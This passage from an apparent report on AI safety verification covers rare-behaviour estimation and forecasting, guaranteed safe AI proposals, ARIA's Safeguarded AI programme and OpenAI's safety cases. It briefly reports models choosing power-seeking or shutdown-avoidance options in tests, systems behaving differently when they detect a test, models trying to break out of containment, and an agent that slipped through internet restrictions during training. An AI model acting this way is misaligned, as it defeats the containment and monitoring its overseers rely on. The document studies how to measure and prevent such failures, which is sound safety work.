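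The other two methods, which Wu and Hilton call activation extrapolation, run ordinary inputs, fit a distribution to the numbers inside the model, and calculate how much of it lies in the region that would produce the target. They never search for an input that produces the target. The simpler one fits a bell curve to the gap between the target's score and the highest score. The more elaborate one splits the last layer's activations into two uncorrelated parts and treats them as independent, as in the heuristic estimates of the previous section. It can then pair any first part with any second part, so 65,536 samples yield $65{,}536^2$ (about 4.3 billion) artificial combinations.

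Both versions of importance sampling had lower errors than the splitting method, which was more accurate than the bell curve. The bell curve was barely better than giving the same answer for every target. The version with separate gradients worked best on the smaller models and the random walk worked best on the larger ones, probably because combinations of tokens matter more in those.

The error measure was $p/q - \ln(p/q) - 1$, where $p$ is now the true probability and $q$ the estimate. An estimate ten times too low gives an error of 6.7 and one ten times too high gives 1.4, a sensible asymmetry for safety work. But before scoring, Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's outputs with a formula fitted to the true probabilities of other target tokens. Someone estimating the probability of a real catastrophe would seldom have a set of comparable events with known probabilities. The "true" probabilities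 of the rarest outputs are also rough, since an event with probability $10^{-9}$ turns up only about four times in 4.3 billion inputs.

Wu and Hilton are still interested in extrapolation because importance sampling fails when nobody can find an input that produces the rare output. They mention a model that computes SHA-256, a standard cryptographic function that scrambles its input into 256 bits. Finding an input that gives a chosen output is infeasible, but treating the output as random immediately gives an estimated probability of $2^{-256}$. The 2024 experiments are also far from realistic use, because the input tokens are independent and the output is a single token, and a developer worried about one specific token could block it.

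### Forecasts from the ten largest probabilities

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) worked with full-size models, mostly from Anthropic's Claude family. They computed the probability that each test query would lead to a bad response, rather than only checking whether it did. A query that the model refuses 999 times in 1,000 carries more risk than one it practically never answers, but a single try would probably look the same for both. They then forecast how high this probability would be for the worst query in a much larger set.

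Let $Q(n)$ be the probability that only one query in $n$ reaches or exceeds. The forecast assumes that for large $n$,

$$-\ln Q(n) = C\, n^{-k}$$

for some positive constants $C$ and $k$. This follows from extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, if the suitably rescaled probabilities belong to a common family of distributions called Gumbel. The method fits the two constants to the ten largest probabilities in the test set and extends the curve. For example, suppose the worst query in 100 elicits the bad response with probability $10^{-8}$ and the worst in 1,000 with probability $10^{-4}$. The exponent has halved, so the forecast is $10^{-2}$ for 10,000 queries and $10^{-1}$ for 100,000.

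In the main test, another model wrote 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Jones and colleagues used 100 to 1,000 test queries to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. They mostly measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, which takes a single run of the model. Their method uses only the top ten test queries, and for comparison they also fitted a log-normal distribution to all of them. Errors are in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means a factor of 10.

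| Forecast for the dangerous substances | Error, top ten | Error, log-normal |
|---|---|---|
| Probability for the worst query | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries above a threshold, from 1,000 queries | 0.76 | 4.04 |
| Chance of at least one bad response, from 1,000 queries | 1.3 | 2.5 |

The average error of 1.7 for the worst query corresponds to a factor of 50. Jones and colleagues also report that 72% of these forecasts were within a factor of 10. If both figures describe the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been off by a factor of at least 3,000 on average. Larger test sets improved accuracy, and 86% of forecasts were within a factor of 10 when 900 queries were used to forecast 90,000. The method underestimated the value 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the log-normal fit, so its errors are more often on the cautious side.

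In a second test, without an attacker, Jones and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet 100,000 job descriptions, such as sales or medical assistant, and multiple-choice questions in which one option was, for instance, to seek power or avoid being shut down. Their forecasts of the highest probability of choosing that option were off by 0.05 on average. For questions on which no description in the test set had pushed the probability above one half, the error was 0.14, against 0.18 for the log-normal fit. The advantage is small in these cases, where a developer would most want a forecast.

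A forecast of this kind comes with no bound on its error. Jones and colleagues tested extrapolations over at most three orders of magnitude, but a company that tests 1,000 queries and serves a billion must extrapolate over six. The top ten test queries also provide no information about a cause of failure that is absent from all of them. If a model misbehaves only in response to a phrase that occurs in one query per million, a test of 1,000 queries would almost certainly produce a smooth curve and a reassuring forecast. Jones and colleagues assume that later queries come from the same distribution as the test queries, but acknowledge that attackers adapt and users find new applications.

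### Measured failure rates for newer models

The certificates and forecasts described here cover models such as GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama-3.3-70B, but not the strongest models of 2026. Developers and outside testers can measure the failure rates of the 2026 models in tests they choose, but a measured rate applies only under the conditions of the test.

Suppose testers switch off a model's safety filters and run it 50 times on a simulated task, and it takes a forbidden action in 15 of the runs. The measured rate is 30%, with a 95% interval from about 18% to 45%. More runs would narrow this interval, but the estimate would still apply only to that task with the filters off. The rate among ordinary users would depend on how often their tasks offer a similar opportunity and how many attempts the filters stop.

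## Guaranteed safe AI: proposals to verify whole systems

Most of the proofs described so far concern a network's outputs. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes proving limits on an AI system's effects on the world. It argues that tests cannot justify enough confidence in a powerful system, because testers may miss a serious fault and the system may behave differently when it detects a test. For example, OpenAI tested ChatGPT for months, but users got around its safeguards within a day of its release.

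### World model, specification and verifier

The proposal has three components. A world model describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a guarantee that the system meets the specification, according to the world model. A simple version of the guarantee is

$$\Pr_{M,\pi}\big[\text{violation of the specification}\big] \le p \quad \text{for every } M \in W,$$

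where $\pi$ is the AI system, $W$ is the set of world models that the designers consider possible, and $p$ is the acceptable risk. Dalrymple and colleagues think that society should ideally choose this risk by collective deliberation.

The set $W$ allows for uncertainty that nobody can express as a probability. Designers can often measure the distribution of sensor noise and put it into each model. They usually can't do this for human behaviour, so Dalrymple and colleagues suggest listing a range of possible behaviours and requiring the proof to hold for all of them. The choice of range strongly affects whether a proof is possible and what it covers. No moving car is provably safe if pedestrians in the model may step in front of it at any moment, but if they may only walk, the proof does not cover a child who runs.

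The closed-loop aircraft proofs already had this form. In the taxiing proof, the world model was the equations of motion and the image generator, and the specification required the aircraft to stay on the runway. Dalrymple and colleagues want to extend the approach to household robots, medical diagnosis and plans for stabilising the climate.

### Levels of assurance

The guarantee can be weaker than a proof of perfect safety. Dalrymple and colleagues rank the possible versions of each component by how much safety they would provide if they worked. Some of the levels are listed below.

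| Component | A low level | A middle level | A high level |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model (0–5) | 1: a trained black-box simulator | 3: causal models that experts have fully audited | 4: models proved consistent with the laws of physics |
| Specification (0–7) | 1: the intuitions of human judges | 3: hand-written rules for limited properties | 7: everything people might want, in all contexts |
| Verifier (0–10) | 1: improvised tests | 6: a search that would cover every input if it ran forever | 9: a proved upper bound on the probability of failure |

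"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" considers a guarantee strong only if the verifier reaches level 8 or higher. At level 8, the verifier can stop after a finite time and report how much it has left unchecked. Level 9 includes proofs that failure is impossible, since these bound the probability of failure at zero.

A strong verifier cannot make up for a weak world model. On these scales, the taxiing proof would rank at about 9 for its verifier but only 1 for its world model, an image generator that is a trained black box.

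Tegmark and Omohundro, who are also among the 2024 paper's 17 authors, had gone further in *Provably Safe Systems* (2023), calling proof the only path to controllable artificial general intelligence (AI with broadly human-level abilities or better). In their scheme, hardware would run only programs that carry a proof of safety, and even a superintelligent program could not do what is provably impossible. The 2024 paper accepts probability bounds, recommends a portfolio of methods and allows that other routes may exist.

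The argument from impossibility applies to the mathematical model, and a physical machine can depart from its model. Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken formally verified systems by exploiting the hardware's physical properties. In some memory chips, reading one row many times can flip bits in the next row, which cannot happen in a model where memory stores exactly what a program writes. Tegmark and Omohundro would extend the proofs to the physical level and add hardware that reveals tampering. This would rule out more attacks, but engineers would still have to confirm by measurement that the chips match the more detailed model.

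### A DNA synthesiser

DNA synthesisers build DNA molecules to order, and some sequences could help someone make a pathogen. Dalrymple and colleagues discuss a narrow and a broad guarantee for these machines.

The narrow guarantee is that a machine cannot make certain known pathogens. With $L$ for a list of forbidden sequences, the property to prove about the machine's software is

$$\forall s: \quad \text{the machine accepts order } s \;\Rightarrow\; s \text{ contains no sequence in } L.$$

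This is an ordinary software property, and Dalrymple and colleagues count it among the tasks that need no complex world model. The proof assumes that the processor runs the program correctly, that the machine builds exactly what the customer ordered, and that nobody bypasses the check. To conclude that the machine is safe, one must also assume that the list includes every dangerous sequence.

The broad guarantee covers sequences that nobody has listed. An AI "bioengineering agent" would verify for each new sequence that the risk of harmful applications stays below a conservative bound. This requires a world model that describes how molecular structure relates to disease. The proof would establish that every accepted sequence is safe enough according to that model, but it would assume that the model's biology is accurate.

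### Missing models and missing data

Critics object that proofs apply to systems of symbols, and that biology has no complete set of rules to translate into symbols. Even with complete rules, a simulation would need detailed starting data. To predict precisely how a new virus affects a person, it might have to represent about 36 trillion cells over several years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of a single bacterial cell with a minimal set of genes. In 2024, a map of about a millionth of a human brain took up 1.4 petabytes, so a map of the whole brain at that resolution would need about 1.4 million petabytes.

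The critics also point to the limits of what formal methods have achieved so far. No self-driving car comes with a proof that it will not crash. Engineers formally checked software for the lander that took the Perseverance rover to Mars, but nobody proved that the landing would be safe. By one analysis, software accounts for about a fifth of the risk of failure on Mars missions, so even perfect software would leave about four fifths of that risk.

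Defenders reply that the critics chose the hardest version of the problem. Checking an order against known pathogens does not require simulating a human body, and the proposal requires a limit on the probability of failure, which need not be zero. The critics answer that a limit of 1% would be of little interest for a machine that malicious users keep trying to exploit. They also suspect that a weak guarantee would need a model almost as detailed as a strong guarantee would.

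The critics are right about the 1% limit, but a strong guarantee does not always need a detailed model. A synthesiser that makes only products with a long record of safe use needs no theory of how unknown sequences affect the body. Dalrymple and colleagues call such rules conservative because they are sufficient for safety but not necessary. The machine would reject every new drug candidate, just as the classifiers of Leino and colleagues abstain on many images that they would have classified correctly. However, the main reason to want a bioengineering agent is to work with new sequences, and a machine that accepts those does need a detailed model.

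Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge the problem of starting data in a footnote. They write that even a perfect theory of physics would not be enough to determine whether a molecule is toxic, because toxicity also depends on the state of human cells. They propose inferring that state from observations and allowing conservatively for uncertainty. This is reasonable, but for a new virus the allowance might be so large that the verifier would have to reject nearly everything.

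Proponents of guaranteed safe AI also reject the claim that the world is too complex to model. They argue that an AI system would need an accurate picture of the world to carry out complicated and dangerous plans reliably, so accurate world models must be possible. However, a dangerous system needs to predict the results of only one successful plan, while a proof has to cover every plan the system might choose. The system's knowledge could also be spread through billions of weights in a form that nobody can audit.

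### Proofs about outputs instead of weights

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintained a widely used software-testing library, likes formal verification but thinks that some of its advocates claim too much. In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, he argues that even a small language model, with a few billion weights, is far too large for verification tools. He adds that proofs that treat rounded numbers as exact will not apply to the real system.

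The proposal can avoid this problem by leaving the weights out of the proof. An AI system might write a program and a proof that the program is correct, and a separate checker would examine the proof before anyone ran the program. Dalrymple and colleagues note that such a checker can be a few hundred lines of code, so people need not understand the AI system or the proof, though they still have to understand the specification.

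This works well when mathematics alone determines whether the output is correct, as with a sorting program. If the output is a robot's movement or advice to a patient, the verifier needs a world model again. Hatfield-Dodds objects that the problem has then only "moved around", because developers must now convince others that the world model is accurate. He would rather they list specific dangers and explain why each is or isn't a concern. He says the proposal that DNA synthesisers should prove their products safe for humans would require "a thousand years of progress in microbiology".

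Dalrymple and colleagues reply to this kind of objection that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit, so regulators can challenge them. A monitor can also compare the model's predictions with events while the system runs, and hand control to a simpler backup system if the two diverge. These are advantages over leaving assumptions unstated, but the stated assumptions may still be false.

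### Where the two sides disagree

Researchers in formal methods divide the verification of AI systems into five challenges: modelling the environment, writing specifications, modelling the learned components, building faster reasoning programs, and designing systems that are easier to verify. The dispute over guaranteed safe AI is mostly about modelling the environment.

Reasoning programs are improving quickly. UA.News' *Google DeepMind formally verifies part of Signal protocol* describes a four-week project in which AI agents helped to prove security properties of parts of Signal, an encrypted messaging protocol. The agents found no new flaws. When the researchers gave them older versions with known flaws, the agents identified the flaws and the proofs failed, as they should. People still provided input and review at key stages. But faster proof search does not help when the environment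 model omits a variable that nobody knew mattered.

Some of the specification problem disappears if engineers state requirements for the whole system. Nobody can define a pedestrian in terms of pixels, but "the car never hits anything" is easy to state in terms of positions. Researchers have also proposed working backwards from such a requirement to the assumptions that would guarantee it. Take a car that travels at 20 metres per second, reacts within half a second and then brakes at 8 metres per second squared. It covers

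$$20 \times 0.5 + \frac{20^2}{2 \times 8} = 35 \text{ metres}$$

before it stops. The car therefore avoids every stationary obstacle if its camera network reports each one at least 35 metres ahead. The equations prove this conditional statement, and testers can measure how often the network meets the condition. A monitor can also watch for signs of trouble, such as a disagreement between camera and radar, but it cannot detect an obstacle that every sensor misses.

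### The cost of errors in the world model

Dalrymple and colleagues give a formula for how errors in the model weaken a guarantee. Suppose a verifier proves that a system is safe for $n$ steps, and the world model is wrong with probability at most $\varepsilon$ at each step. The system is then safe in reality with probability at least

$$(1 - \varepsilon)^n.$$

With one step per second and $\varepsilon = 10^{-6}$, the guaranteed probability is 99.6% for an hour of operation. For a year it is about $2 \times 10^{-14}$, which is practically no guarantee. Stopping the system every hour to verify it again helps only if someone also corrects the model, because the hourly guarantees multiply to the same probability over a year.

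A 99% guarantee for a year requires $\varepsilon$ below about $3 \times 10^{-10}$. By the $3/n$ rule for failure-free tests, showing this from observation alone would take roughly 300 years of recordings in which the model was never wrong. The same limits on statistical evidence therefore apply to the world model instead of the AI system. Designers can avoid some of these limits by making the model deliberately cautious, or by relying on physical laws that have held up in a vast range of experiments.

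An error rate measured in ordinary use may also underestimate the errors of a system that searches for plans. When the system considers thousands of plans, some will pass the verifier only because the model is wrong about them. Dalrymple and colleagues warn of the same effect in specifications, where a measure that tracks harm well in normal situations can fail once a system optimises against it.

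For open-ended settings, the proposal mostly moves the gap into the world model rather than closing it. This can still be worthwhile. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that the rules of chess are much simpler than a program that plays chess well, so people may be able to check a world model even when they could never check the AI system. Engineers can also reuse one model for many systems. An imperfect model can still save lives. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and better theory later helped bring the failure rate below 0.4% per decade without anyone proving that a bridge would stand.

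The gap is smallest where people built the environment themselves, as with a programming language whose rules are written down in full.

### The Safeguarded AI programme

The largest test of these ideas described here is Safeguarded AI, a programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) that Dalrymple originally directed. It began in mid-2024 and is due to end in late 2027. According to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025), the programme had £59 million, and nine teams would work on guarantees for uses such as infrastructure, healthcare and manufacturing. One Oxford project aims to coordinate millions of electric vehicles, heat pumps and batteries on Britain's power grid. Grid operators have avoided the project's learning method because it lacked safety guarantees.

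ARIA had also planned to pay a dedicated team to develop AI systems that could use its verification tools. Applications closed in October 2025, and the work was to run from early 2026 to the end of 2027, but ARIA cancelled it. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that general-purpose models had improved faster than he expected and would probably acquire many of the necessary abilities anyway. He had already thought it more likely than not that no applicant would be chosen.

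The programme also changed its aims. It had set out to build a consensus that powerful AI should act only through a "gatekeeper" that verifies its outputs. Ammann writes in *Safeguarded AI*, the revised plan of May 2026, that a timely international consensus on this has become less likely. The programme moved the £18 million meant for training AI systems into open-source tools for mathematical modelling and proof, and made cybersecurity its first area of application. Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall to protect the internet connections of power grids, water systems and air traffic control.

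Such proofs have a good record in cybersecurity. In an earlier American programme, verified software components withstood sustained attacks by expert testers on real systems, including a manned helicopter. The method was hard to extend to larger systems because the proofs took so much work to write, and Ammann expects AI to reduce that work.

ARIA attributes the change to the speed of AI progress, not the difficulty of modelling the physical world. Even so, the new focus avoids much of that difficulty, because people design a firewall's rules and the format of its inputs. ARIA still lists energy, transport and medical devices as later targets. It also acknowledges in the plan that as proofs become easier to produce, trust comes to depend on the specifications and assumptions, which people still have to check.

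By May 2026 the programme had committed all of its tools budget but not all of its applications budget. The revised plan sets out aims and does not report a finished system with a guarantee. ARIA expects to fund only a few more projects through its open call, according to its programme page, *Safeguarded AI*.

### Safety cases for frontier training

Leading AI developers do not offer guarantees of this kind. OpenAI has instead begun to use safety cases, the structured arguments from evidence that Dong and colleagues applied to an underwater vehicle. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful behaviour. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges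 that it is hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

The guidelines cover three kinds of safeguard: training that discourages harmful behaviour, containment of the model, and live monitoring. According to 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a report on the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, someone from another team must write a dissenting report looking for flaws in the argument. Senior leaders then review the case, and any of them can veto the training run. Training stops automatically if nobody responds to a priority alert in time. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines do not cover the use of models inside or outside the company. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi was unsure the guidelines would be enough but thought full adoption would go far beyond current practice.

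By November the company had put part of this into effect. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that the company has introduced safety cases and requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and then to public release. The company considers it responsible to train frontier models without live internet access, and has teams of its strongest models try to break out of the containment. These attempts resemble the automated search for failures at level 4 of Dalrymple and colleagues' verifier scale. They can reveal weaknesses, but they do not prove a limit on the probability of escape, and a later model may find a route that the current ones missed.

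OpenAI has since proposed common standards under which companies would show that they have adequate safeguards whenever one of their models is about to pass a set capability limit. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) notes that the proposal leaves open how anyone would enforce the limits.

A safety case can include proofs about individual components, and containment is a natural place for them. In September 2026, one of OpenAI's agents got through a gap in the company's internet restrictions during training and queried a public chatbot. A verified firewall would have stopped the agent if the gap came from software failing to enforce its rules, but if the rules themselves allowed the connection, the firewall could have met its specification and still let the agent through.
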